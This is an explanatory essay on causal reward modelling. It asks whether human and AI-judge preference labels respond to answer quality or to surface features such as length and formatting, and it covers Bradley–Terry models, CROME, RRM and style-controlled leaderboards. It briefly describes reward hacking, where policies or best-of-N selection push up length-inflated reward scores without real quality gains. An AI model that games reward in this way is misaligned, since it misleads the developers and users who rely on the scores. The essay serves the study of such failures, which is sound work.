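# Whether human and AI preference labels are caused by quality or by surface features

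## What does it mean to say that quality causes a preference label?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a labeller preferred. For example, the responses may be two answers that language models wrote to a question about global warming. The labeller may be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that compares or scores responses. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and fit a reward model to them, which gives any response a score. They then use the scores to train other language models or select their outputs. When people supply the labels, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

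So it matters what labellers respond to. A response has quality attributes, which make it better for its prompt, such as correctness or relevance. It also has surface features, which anyone can see without judging the content, such as length, bold text or a confident tone. The two often go together in the data, and reward models often end up rewarding length or formatting in itself. Causal reward modelling is a family of methods meant to prevent this by using a causal model of the data to train a reward model that responds to quality attributes and ignores surface features. Much of this work relies on the labelling assumption, which is that quality attributes plus random error produce the labels, and surface features have no separate effect on them.

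### From comparisons to scores

A human labeler reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, usually under guidelines about what "better" should mean. An AI judge gets the same material, with an instruction to rank the two responses or to score each of them. If it scores them, the response with the higher score becomes the preferred one. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, which proposes a causal method named CROME, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 as a judge to evaluate their results. They told it to go by accurate, relevant and comprehensive content, and not by style, formatting, length or politeness unless these affect how clear or useful the content is. They would not have needed this instruction if the judge could be trusted to ignore length anyway.

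Papers do not always identify the labeller correctly. Srivastava and colleagues train on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 60,000 preference pairs, and describe it as human preference data. GPT-4 produced the ratings, so any claim about what causes "human labels" in such a set is a claim about an AI judge.

Whoever gives it, the label itself holds very little: this response, not that one. It carries no reason. To get from many such records to a score, most developers use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $Q$ and responses $A_1$ and $A_2$, the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that a labeller prefers $A_1$ at

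$$P(A_1 \succ A_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(s(Q,A_1) - s(Q,A_2)\big) = \frac{e^{s(Q,A_1)}}{e^{s(Q,A_1)} + e^{s(Q,A_2)}},$$

where $s$ is the score and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two scores counts. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. The difference is also the log-odds of the choice, the logarithm of the probability of preferring $A_1$ divided by the probability of preferring $A_2$.

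Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the standard way to build the scorer. Developers take a language model that has already learned to follow instructions, read out its internal representation of the prompt and the response, and put a small extra component on top, typically a single linear layer, that turns this representation into one number. Training adjusts the whole so as to make the average of

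$$-\log \sigma\big(s(Q,A_w) - s(Q,A_l)\big)$$

as small as possible, where $A_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $A_l$ the one that lost. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often labellers in fact chose each response. Any property of the text that helps with this will earn weight in the score, whatever the reason it helps.

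The formula can also be read as describing a choice based on score plus random error. Suppose a labeller's impression of each response equals its score plus an error, and the labeller picks the response with the better impression. If the two errors are drawn independently from the same Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the chance of picking $A_1$ is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. The formula is the same whether the score reflects correctness alone, length alone, or something else.

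Developers use the finished reward model in several ways. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce more responses like those that scored well. In best-of-N selection, the language model generates N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can also use a reward model to produce new preference labels. In the ICLR conference version of the CROME paper, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this over three rounds. They sampled four responses to each prompt, labelled the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trained the language model on those pairs. All three methods select for high scores, so if some of the score comes from length, they will select for long responses. This is an example of reward hacking,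 in which scores rise but the quality they were supposed to track does not.

### Cause as intervention

In everyday speech "the labeller preferred it because it was correct" can mean several things, including that the labeller would give correctness as the reason. The sense that causal reward modelling needs is narrower. A feature of a response causes the label if changing that feature alone would change the probability that the labeller prefers the response. In the notation of causal inference, with $L = 1$ when the labeller prefers the first response and $F$ for some feature of it, the question is whether

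$$P\big(L = 1 \mid do(F = f)\big)$$

varies with $f$ while everything else about the pair stays as it was. The $do$ marks a change that someone makes, as opposed to a value that someone merely observes. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), a survey, fits preference labels into the same mould: the prompt is the context, the pair of responses is the treatment, and the label is the outcome.

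A feature can predict preference labels without causing them. If the longer response wins two times out of three in some data set, one explanation is that labellers like length. Another is that the stronger of the two models that wrote the responses writes longer and more accurate responses, and labellers like accuracy. To separate the two explanations using the definition, a researcher can pad a losing response without adding anything of substance and ask for new labels. If the response's chance of winning does not change, length was not a cause of the labels.

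The probabilities in the definition depend on who is labelling and under what conditions. For example, length might affect the choices of hurried workers but not those of careful experts. The claim that length causes preference labels is therefore incomplete unless we specify whose labels.

Changing one attribute alone is harder with a text than with, say, the dose of a drug. Adding a missing step to a proof also makes the proof longer. We might therefore want to know the total effect of completeness, including any effect of the added length, or the effect of length with the content held fixed. Srivastava and colleagues use the total effect to define their ideal altered response. They set one quality attribute to a new value, let the change carry through to whatever depends on it, and hold the background conditions constant. They call producing such a text intractable and have a language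 model write an approximation. The labelling assumption concerns the effect of length with content fixed, since it rules out any *separate* effect of surface features. It is therefore consistent with a labeller who prefers complete proofs and so usually prefers longer ones.

Under this definition, both quality and surface features can cause a label, just as both rain and a sprinkler can wet a lawn. The labelling assumption is that surface features have no separate effect, which is a much stronger claim than that quality matters, or even that it matters most.

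### CROME's causal graph

CROME is a convenient example because it states most of its assumptions. Srivastava and colleagues begin with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt is $Q$ and the response is $A$. The response has a few quality attributes $C(A)$, which the paper calls causal, and many more surface features $SP(A)$, which it calls spurious. Calling them "spurious" prejudges the question, so "surface feature" is the safer term until the evidence is in. The prompt determines which quality attributes are relevant, such as fidelity for a translation or working code for a programming question. Surface features can be linked to both the prompt and the quality attributes, but the graph doesn't specify how. The appendix describes one mechanism, in which the habits of the person or model that wrote the response, such as giving long answers, affect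 the whole text, so style and substance vary together.

Then there is the true reward $R^*$, the real worth of the response as an answer to the prompt. It receives arrows from the prompt and the quality attributes and from nothing else:

$$R^*(Q,A) = f^*\big(Q, C(A)\big), \qquad \text{hence} \qquad R^* \perp SP(A) \mid Q, C(A).$$

The expression on the right means that, given the prompt and the quality attributes, the true reward is independent of the surface features. For example, once we know how correct, relevant and complete an answer is, knowing its length doesn't help us predict its true reward.

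Length and worth can still be related overall. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and that 80% of its correct answers are long, compared with 20% of its wrong ones. Then 80% of its long answers are correct, compared with 20% of its short ones, so someone who had to choose between a long and a short answer without reading them would do better to pick the long one. But among the correct answers, long and short ones have the same true reward. The overall correlation comes from this particular model's tendency to write longer answers when they are correct.

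Srivastava and colleagues therefore also assume that the relation between quality attributes and reward is stable. It would stay the same if the whole process of writing and labelling were repeated with a different response generator or labeller, while correlations involving surface features might change. To see the appeal of this assumption, suppose the model above were replaced with one that pads its answers to questions it can't answer correctly. Longer answers would then be wrong more often, so a reward model that had learned to favour length would fail, while one that had learned to check correctness would still work.

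Changing the labeller is more of a problem, because the relation then holds only if different labellers map the same quality attributes to the same reward. People who agree on every attribute of a response can still weigh the attributes differently. In one of Srivastava and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. The benchmark's preferred response declines and suggests a lawyer, but CROME and both of the reward models compared with it favour the response that drafts the notice. Srivastava and colleagues call this a subjective boundary case, which seems right, but in a subjective case there may be no single $f^*$ that labellers share.

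Other researchers draw the graph differently. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) assumes that a response comes from two hidden variables, the intention behind the prompt and a set of artifacts that are independent of the prompt. CROME allows surface features to depend on the prompt, as they surely do when a user asks for a table. Both graphs are assumed rather than inferred from data, and the survey *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* warns that a model of how preference data arise may be misspecified when researchers ignore important assumptions.

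### Three claims that are easy to run together

A reader who accepts CROME's graph may think that the labelling assumption came with it. It did not, or not visibly. Three claims are in play:

1. The quality claim. The true quality of a response depends only on the prompt and the quality attributes: $R^* = f^*(Q, C(A))$.
2. The labelling assumption. True quality plus random error produces the observed labels. In Bradley–Terry form, $P(A_1 \succ A_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(R^*(Q,A_1) - R^*(Q,A_2)\big)$, with no further term for surface features.
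3. The oracle claim. An oracle model, meaning the language model that a causal method consults about such things, can name the quality attributes for a given prompt.

The quality claim is about what makes answers good, so no experiment on labellers could refute it. It is close to true by definition, because if "quality attributes" means everything that bears on quality, quality depends on nothing else. The dispute is over which features count as quality attributes, including whether length or formatting sometimes does.

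Unlike the quality claim, the labelling assumption is about the labellers, and it can be false even when the quality claim is true. A tired worker might mark the longer answer whenever both look plausible, but that doesn't make longer answers better.

"Random error" here means mistakes that don't depend on what the responses look like. A labeller who misreads one pair in ten in this way still satisfies the labelling assumption in its general form, though the exact shape of the Bradley–Terry curve may no longer fit. Two labellers can disagree often and both satisfy it, so low agreement doesn't refute the assumption. Mistakes violate it when they favour the longer, bolder or more confident response. High accuracy doesn't establish the assumption either, as explained below.

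The oracle claim is about a language model's judgement of how answers *should* be rated, and has no direct bearing on what influenced any labeller. In Srivastava and colleagues' set-up, the oracle is given the prompt and two example answers and must return five attributes needed to rate an answer, with importance weights that sum to one. For a prompt that asked for a table of two causes of global warming, it returned accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). The oracle thus counted format and conciseness as quality attributes, although the paper gives formatting and length as its standard examples of spurious ones. Including them may be correct when the prompt asks for a table, but the oracle's list need not match the paper's general definitions.

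Srivastava and colleagues compared the lists of five attributes produced by two oracles, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, for 50 random prompts from UltraFeedback. On average, 3.7 of the five attributes matched according to one AI judge and 3.5 according to another. The lists therefore agree fairly well on what matters in an answer. But they would agree just as well if every label in UltraFeedback had gone to the longer response, so their agreement isn't evidence that these attributes caused the labels.

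CROME states the quality claim as an explicit assumption. It also states the oracle claim, but more cautiously over time. In 2025 it described the method as grounded in an explicit causal model. In 2026 it described the method as "inspired by" a "conceptual" causal model, and the attributes as those that are causally relevant or that "the oracle deems to be". The paper first presents its training procedure, which supplements the original pairs with altered responses and ties, as if the true quality attributes were known, and then drops that assumption.

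The labelling assumption gets no such sentence. The graph has no separate box for the label. The box for $R^*$ is captioned "Human Labelled or Ground Truth Reward", which treats the two as interchangeable. An independence that is plausible for true quality is therefore also assumed for the labels, for which it is an open question. The stability assumption makes the same substitution when it refers to repeating the "reward labeling" with another labeller, as though labelling simply read off $R^*$. In the 2025 paper's theoretical analysis, the reward model is fitted to the difference in true reward between two answers, which leaves out the labels and any error or bias in them.

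Srivastava and colleagues call $R^*$ the "true, idealized reward" in their appendix, so a more charitable reading is that their graph is not about labels at all. But the training data consist of labels, so the graph would then be missing the link between idealized reward and the data. They do discuss how surface features come to be correlated with reward in the data. They mention that the generator's habits may affect both style and substance, and that some features may "happen to co-occur with preferred answers". They do not list the possibility that labellers chose the answers because of those features.

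Other papers are more explicit, some for the labelling assumption and some against it. Yang and colleagues write of spurious features that "are not causally related to human labels", which states the assumption directly. When they later draw their own graph, they describe the non-causal factors as those that do not influence the *true reward*, without distinguishing this from the first formulation. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an older paper on length bias in RLHF, has a graph in which unobserved annotator bias and noise also affect the preference labels. The labels there do not reflect quality alone, although the bias in question is mainly unfair judgement of groups of people, and length enters separately, as a confounding factor in what the reward model learns.

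The clearest treatment is in *RRM* (2024), a paper on robust reward model training whose method serves as a baseline for CROME. In its graph, the label has two possible causes. One is a signal that depends on the prompt and the two responses together, and the other is an artifact, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, that depends only on the responses. The paper sets out two hypotheses, one in which the artifact affects the label and one in which it doesn't, and its first proposition is that ordinary reward model training cannot always distinguish them. Whether the artifact affects the label is the right question, but the paper then treats the hypothesis that it doesn't as the *desired* behaviour of a reward model and builds its method to enforce it. How a reward model should behave is not evidence of how the labellers behaved. If they did respond to length, a reward model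 that ignores length is correcting their judgments. That correction may be right, but it has to be justified by something other than the labels.

### A toy labeller

For example, a labeller might judge answers to factual questions, where each answer is either correct or wrong and either long or short. The labeller's log-odds of preferring one answer over another are 2 for being the correct one plus 1 for being the longer one. In this example, length adds nothing to the worth of the answers, so the quality claim holds. A second labeller satisfies the labelling assumption, with a weight of 2 on correctness and 0 on length.

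| Choice | Weight 1 on length | Weight 0 on length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and long over wrong and short | 95% | 88% |
| Correct and short over wrong and long | 73% | 88% |
| The longer of two equally correct answers | 73% | 50% |

The log-odds behind the first column are $2+1=3$, $2-1=1$ and $0+1=1$; behind the second they are 2, 2 and 0.

If we define causes by intervention, correctness and length both cause the first labeller's choices. This labeller prefers a short correct answer to a long wrong one 73% of the time. If we pad the correct answer to the same length as the wrong one without altering its content, the figure rises to 88%. If we then also cut the wrong answer down to the length of a short one, it rises to 95%. Only length changed, so length caused these increases. The second labeller prefers the correct answer 88% of the time in all three cases.

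The first labeller gives correctness twice as much weight as length and usually picks a correct answer over a wrong one, even when the wrong one is longer. If the correct answer is longer in half of the pairs, this labeller is right 84% of the time, the same as a labeller who ignores length and puts a weight of about 1.67 on correctness. If the correct answer is longer in four pairs out of five, the first labeller is right 91% of the time, compared with 88% for a labeller who gives correctness the same weight but ignores length. Responding to length helps there because the longer answer is usually correct. An audit that only counted how often labels agree with the truth would therefore rate the first labeller higher, despite that labeller violating the assumption that the other satisfies.

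Now suppose the correct answer is the longer one in every pair. The data then give a single figure, 95%, and any two weights that add up to 3 explain it equally well, such as 2 and 1, 3 and 0, or 0 and 3. In this situation the two hypotheses of *RRM* cannot be told apart, and more labels of the same kind would not help.

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pairs covering every combination of correctness and length would recover the first labeller's weights. It would score a correct long answer at 3, a correct short one at 2, a wrong long one at 1 and a wrong short one at 0 (up to a constant, since only differences count). Length did cause the labels, and the reward model estimates the size of its effect correctly, so the usual diagnosis that reward models mistake a correlation in the data for a cause does not apply. But its scores overstate the quality of every long answer by one point.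 Best-of-N selection increases this bias toward length. Between two correct answers of different length, the labeller picks the longer one 73% of the time, while a developer who always keeps the higher-scoring answer picks it every time.

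## When is length or formatting part of quality?

In the toy example, the labeller's preference for long answers was a mistake only because, by stipulation, length added nothing to their worth. We can't stipulate this about real responses, because their surface features can affect their quality. For example, a recipe with numbered steps is easier to cook from than the same recipe in one paragraph. If a labeller prefers the numbered version, the labelling assumption may have failed, or the numbering may be a quality attribute.

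The main conceptual objection to the assumption is that it needs a line between quality and surface features, which researchers do not draw consistently. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a causal model in which hidden features of the text, including style and length, determine the labeller's reward. The paper later gives length and formatting as examples of spurious features that a reward model may rely on "instead of the true causal factors". Each description fits some responses, because length can accompany a preferred answer for different reasons.

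### Three roles of length

Sometimes length is a by-product of completeness. Suppose someone asks about the side effects of a drug, and one answer lists six while the other lists two. A labeller who wants a full list will choose the longer answer, and would choose it just as often if someone padded the shorter one to the same length. Completeness causes both the length and the label here, and length has no effect of its own, so the labelling assumption holds.

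A surface feature can also improve quality. Headings in a long guide help readers find the part they need, so removing them would make the guide worse even if every sentence stayed the same. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar devices improved how well people remembered and applied what they had learned. Those people were studying, not choosing between two answers, so the result shows that formatting can help readers but leaves open whether labellers reward it for that reason. If they do, headings affect the label by making the answer easier to use. The labelling assumption then holds as long as ease of use counts as a quality attribute, but a reward model that ignores headings will miss something good.

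Finally, length can sway the labeller without improving the answer. This is the only role of length that violates the labelling assumption. A labeller who lacks the time or knowledge to check two answers may assume the longer one is more thorough, and padding would have the same effect.

Loading time may be a pure cue, because a longer wait does not improve the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on comparisons that users make while chatting. Users tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they associate the wait with more careful thinking, but concedes that some unmeasured factor might explain the correlation.

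The same feature can play all three roles at once. For example, bold type may help a hurried reader find the key sentence and also make a weak answer look authoritative.

### Total and direct effects

When length itself affects the label, whether as a means to quality or as a cue, "the effect of completeness" can mean two things. Let $C = 1$ if a response is complete and 0 if it is not, let $N$ be its length in words, and let $L = 1$ if the labeller prefers it to some fixed rival. The total effect of completeness lets the length change along with the content:

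$$P(L=1 \mid do(C=1)) - P(L=1 \mid do(C=0)).$$

The direct effect holds the length at some value $n$:

$$P(L=1 \mid do(C=1, N=n)) - P(L=1 \mid do(C=0, N=n)).$$

In this set-up, length is a mediator, meaning it lies on a path from the cause to the outcome. The direct effect excludes any effect that passes through length.

Suppose a question has four parts, and the rival answer covers two of them in 200 words. A labeller gives each answer half a point for every part it covers and half a point for every 100 words. The log-odds that the labeller chooses an answer are its points minus the other answer's points.

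| Answer | Parts | Words | Points | Chance of beating the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, like the rival | 2 | 200 | 2 | 50% |
| Complete, at its natural length | 4 | 400 | 4 | 88% |
| Complete, held to 200 words | 4 | 200 | 3 | 73% |

The total effect of completeness is 38 percentage points, and the direct effect, with length held fixed, is 23. On the log-odds scale, the direct effect is exactly half the total effect.

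Whether the adjustment should remove that half depends on why the labeller gives points for words. One labeller might give points for relevant explanation, which takes words. Squeezing four parts into 200 words leaves 50 words for each instead of 100, so the answer is worse and the adjustment has removed quality. Another labeller might give the same points for any words at all, in which case the adjustment has removed a bias. As long as no answer in the data contains padding, the two labellers choose each answer with the same probability. If someone pads the rival to 400 words, the first labeller still prefers the complete answer 88% of the time, but the second does so only 73% of the time.

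The direct effect is also hard to estimate from ordinary data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete responses often need elaboration, so few responses are both complete and succinct. Labellers seldom see the kind of answer described in the third row of the table.

### The right amount depends on the task and the user

Even a labeller who cares only about quality may want long answers to some prompts and short ones to others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate this with the conciseness $z$ of a response:

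$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_0 (z - \gamma_0)^2 & \text{for summarising,} \\ \beta_1 (z - \gamma_1)^2 & \text{for creative writing,} \end{cases} \qquad \gamma_0 > \gamma_1.$$

If $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are negative, the reward is highest at $z = \gamma_0$ for a summary and at $z = \gamma_1$ for a story, and it decreases as $z$ moves away from that value in either direction. Since $\gamma_0$ is larger, the best summary is more concise than the best story.

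Suppose both $\beta$s are $-4$, $\gamma_0 = 0.8$ and $\gamma_1 = 0.3$, and two responses differ only in conciseness, one at 0.8 and the other at 0.3. The more concise response scores 1 point higher for a summary and wins 73% of the time, but it scores 1 point lower for a story and wins 27% of the time. If half the prompts ask for summaries and half for stories, it wins half of all comparisons. An analyst who fits one coefficient for conciseness to the pooled labels will find no effect, although conciseness influenced the choice on every prompt.

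The Bradley–Terry model doesn't remove the prompt's effect on how much conciseness matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so only what the prompt adds equally to their scores cancels out.

Quality also depends on the user. A cardiologist and a patient may type the same question about a heart drug, and a paragraph on dosing may be useful to one and clutter to the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a similar case in which medical experts ask about niche topics, receive long answers full of jargon, and prefer them that way. The experts aren't making a mistake, but their labels would be a poor guide to what other people want. In CROME's graph, the true reward depends only on the prompt and the quality attributes, so it can't differ between users unless the prompt indicates who is asking.

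### Three standards of quality

Suppose a labeller compares two texts with identical sentences and prefers the one with headings. Whether this is evidence against the labelling assumption depends on what makes an answer better.

One possible standard defines quality as whatever the labeller prefers. The true reward is then the score that best predicts the labeller's choices, and anything that changes those choices, including headings, is a quality attribute. The labelling assumption becomes true by definition. If padding makes labellers prefer an answer, padding is quality, and no experiment could show otherwise. Causal reward modelling is still useful under this standard, since a feature can accompany preferred answers without causing the preference. But a developer who accepts the standard has no reason to remove an effect that length really had on labellers' choices.

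A more demanding standard is what the labeller would prefer after careful thought, with time to read both answers and check the facts. The labelling assumption is then that actual choices differ from considered ones only by random error, which could easily be false. Under this standard, headings are part of quality if the labeller still prefers them after a careful reading, and only a cue if the preference disappears. It is hard to specify how much thought and what help the labeller should get. A labeller who cannot follow a proof will not judge it much better after an hour, and may trust the longer version even more.

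We can also use an external standard, such as a verified answer to a sum, a program's performance on tests, or experts' written criteria. The labelling assumption is easiest to check this way, and we have reason to expect it to fail in some cases. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examined votes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. It reports that people's preferences often decide the ranking on problems where those preferences do not reliably reflect correctness.

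Correctness alone is too narrow a definition of quality because it cannot rank two correct answers. A steady preference for the clearer one would count as an effect of something other than quality. Expert criteria can include clarity, but the experts then have to decide whether to include headings and brevity too, and a lawyer and a teacher may decide differently. CROME uses similar criteria, but an oracle language model writes the lists of attributes instead of an expert.

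The labelling assumption is worth testing only under a standard by which labellers can be wrong. Careful thought and external criteria are both such standards, but the same label can be right by one and wrong by the other, so researchers who report a "bias" should specify which standard they used.

### Should rankings correct for style?

Length can also change leaderboard results. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline model wins 50% of the time against itself by construction. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

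They treat length as an "undesirable mediator" and estimate the direct effect of the model on the judge's preference. Their regression predicts the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\big(\Delta / \mathrm{sd}(\Delta)\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\, d_x\Big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $d_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The $\tanh$ function flattens out, so each extra word counts for less. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, as if both models had written equally long answers. The baseline model's win rate then varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The remaining gap may reflect useful content that the concise answers left out.

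LMSYS, the group that founded Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), applied a similar correction to human votes. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + w \cdot z\big), \qquad z_f \propto \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}.$$

Here $r$ is a model's rating, and $f$ is either length in tokens (words or pieces of words) or the number of headers, lists or bold phrases. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token difference count for more between short responses (40 against 20) than between long ones (520 against 500). With all four features controlled, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

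There are good reasons to correct rankings for length. If verbosity raises a model's rank, developers can improve their position by making their models verbose. Dubois and colleagues add that a user can change the length of a model's responses with a short instruction, so an evaluation of the model shouldn't depend heavily on length. Scale AI controls for length, formatting and loading time because it wants its ranking to reflect "underlying capabilities rather than superficial aspects of presentation".

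Critics answer that the correction also discards real quality. LMSYS conceded much of this at the outset. Its analysis was observational, and it noted that explaining a reasoning question step by step may make an answer both longer and better. It also described length as a confounder, a factor that distorts the comparison. But length is part of how a model answers, and if some of the benefit to the reader comes through length, the correction removes that benefit too.

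Dubois and colleagues tested their own length-control method by cutting most of a GPT-4 model's responses down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and of similar length. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A simple version of length control raised it to 25.9%, because the bad answers were also the short ones and the regression attributed their losses to length. Adding a penalty on the length coefficient reduced the win rate to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises the related objection that the method needs both long and short responses from every model, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

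It is also unclear whether corrected rankings are more accurate. Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but Arena's voters may themselves respond to surface features, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge. The result suggests that the AI judge favoured length in a way that voters didn't, but it doesn't show that length is worthless. Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings from a French arena with external benchmarks and found no evidence that style control made the rankings track capability better. They recommend publishing rankings both with and without style control.

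Style control has nevertheless been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *RSI Arena*. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduced a version that also controls for emoji and emotional tone. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the search leaderboard returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there than in chat. In May 2026 Arena added a correction for a bias towards the response on the left in some battles. This correction is much easier to defend than style control, because a response's position on the screen has no bearing on its quality.

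Longer answers were probably better in one case from Huang and colleagues. They had AI agents train chat models, collected human votes on the results, and gave the agents three more days to improve their models using those votes. One model's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and the model's style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below. If the agent had only added padding and the style control had worked perfectly, the rating should hardly have moved. The original answers were probably too short to be complete, though the control's single length coefficient may also correct too little for such a large change.

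## What evidence could show that quality, and not a surface feature, caused a label?

Votes alone can't show whether people liked the chat model's longer answers for the extra content or the extra length. Other evidence can, though some kinds rule out many more rival explanations than others. The weakest kind is a correlation in existing labels, and the strongest comes from experiments in which the researcher knows which response is better before labeling begins.

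### Correlation and statistical controls

A correlation between length and preference does not by itself show whether length or correctness caused the labels. Suppose the longer response wins 73% of the comparisons in a data set. A labeller who considers only length, with a weight of 1, would produce this figure. So would a labeller who considers only correctness, with a weight of 2, if every pair has one correct answer and that answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. This second labeller picks the correct answer 88% of the time, so the longer answer wins $0.8 \times 88\% + 0.2 \times 12\% = 73\%$ of the comparisons.

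A regression that controls for correctness would recover the second labeller's weights of 2 for correctness and 0 for length if correctness were measured perfectly. Real measures contain mistakes. If a checker identifies the correct answer in nine pairs out of ten, and its mistakes are unrelated to length, the regression gives a weight of about 1.2 to correctness and 0.6 to length, even though the labeller ignores length. This happens because the longer answer is correct in 31% of the pairs where the checker picks the shorter one. The longer answer tends to win those pairs, and the regression attributes those wins to length. Any quality attribute that the researcher fails to record, such as clarity, can have the same effect.

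More labels would not help, because they would only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* distinguishes identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data of this kind could answer the question, from estimation, which is how precisely a finite amount of data answers it. For example, if the only evaluator is an AI judge biased toward long responses, the effect of a change on users is not identifiable from the judge's scores.

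### Two responses to one prompt

For each preference label, one labeller compares two responses to the same prompt. The longer response therefore can't win just because hard questions get longer answers or some labellers are easy to please. Researchers can also use pairs written by a single model, which removes differences in ability between models, and randomise which response goes on the left, in case labellers favour that side.

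Every difference between the two texts remains. When a model answers the same question twice, one answer may be longer because it includes a step that the other skipped.

### When are existing labels enough?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which we could learn causes from labels that already exist. They treat the prompt $x$ and the responses $y$ and $y'$ as a treatment, like a drug in a trial. $L(x; y, y')$ stands for the label that a labeller would give to this combination, with 1 meaning a preference for $y$. Every labeller has such a potential label for every combination of texts, but we observe only the one for the texts they actually saw. The aim is to estimate the average over labellers, $\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')]$. Three assumptions are sufficient:

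- Consistency: the recorded label is the potential label for the recorded texts. This would fail if, say, a website cut off the end of a response before showing it.
- No unobserved confounding: the potential labels are statistically independent of which texts a labeller received.
- Overlap: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Under these assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X = x, Y = y, Y' = y'],$$

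so the rate at which labellers chose $y$ in the data is also the rate at which they would choose it if someone assigned them these texts. With the Bradley–Terry model, this also fixes the difference between the two scores.

The assumption of no unobserved confounding fails when users write their own prompts. A user's aim or expertise affects what they ask, and so which responses they see, as well as which responses they like. For example, medical experts who want jargon would supply most of the labels on jargon-filled answers. Arena's users write their own prompts, so its votes have this problem. A researcher who knows each user's aim can group users by aim and analyse each group separately, provided there is overlap within each group. Assigning prompts to labellers at random removes the problem.

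Confounding in this sense depends on who scores the texts. If longer answers are usually more correct, the problem is instead one of overlap, because there are few short correct answers and long incorrect ones to compare.

Overlap fails in practice for exact texts because almost every response appears only once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore also assume latent sufficiency, meaning that a limited set of features $Z$ captures everything about the texts that affects the labeller's reward. Overlap then only has to hold for combinations of features, and we can predict the label for a new pair from the average label of old pairs with the same features.

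Latent sufficiency is a demanding assumption, because leaving out one feature that matters biases the estimates for the others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar concede that nobody can list all the features that matter, and a model that learns features from the data may pick up ones that only correlate with the real causes. The framework also doesn't specify what the features are. $Z$ may include length, and length might have a large effect even if every assumption held. The framework's assumptions therefore don't support the labelling assumption, but they describe data that could test it.

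### What missing overlap does

In the toy example with a correct answer that is always the longer one, labellers with very different weights choose it 95% of the time. They differ only on pairs that the data do not contain:

| Weights on correctness and length | Correct and long over wrong and short | Correct and short over wrong and long |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 and 1 | 95% | 73% |
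| 0 and 3 | 95% | 5% |

A few pairs of the missing kind would be enough to rule out the last labeller, but estimating the 73% to within five percentage points takes about 300. If one pair in a hundred is of this kind, the researcher needs about 30,000 labels in total.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much weak overlap worsens reward models, using UltraFeedback, whose responses have scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used this formula to produce the labels. They built training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the correlation between the two attributes ranged from 0 to 0.9. They tested each reward model on new pairs of the same kind, and on shifted pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

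| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

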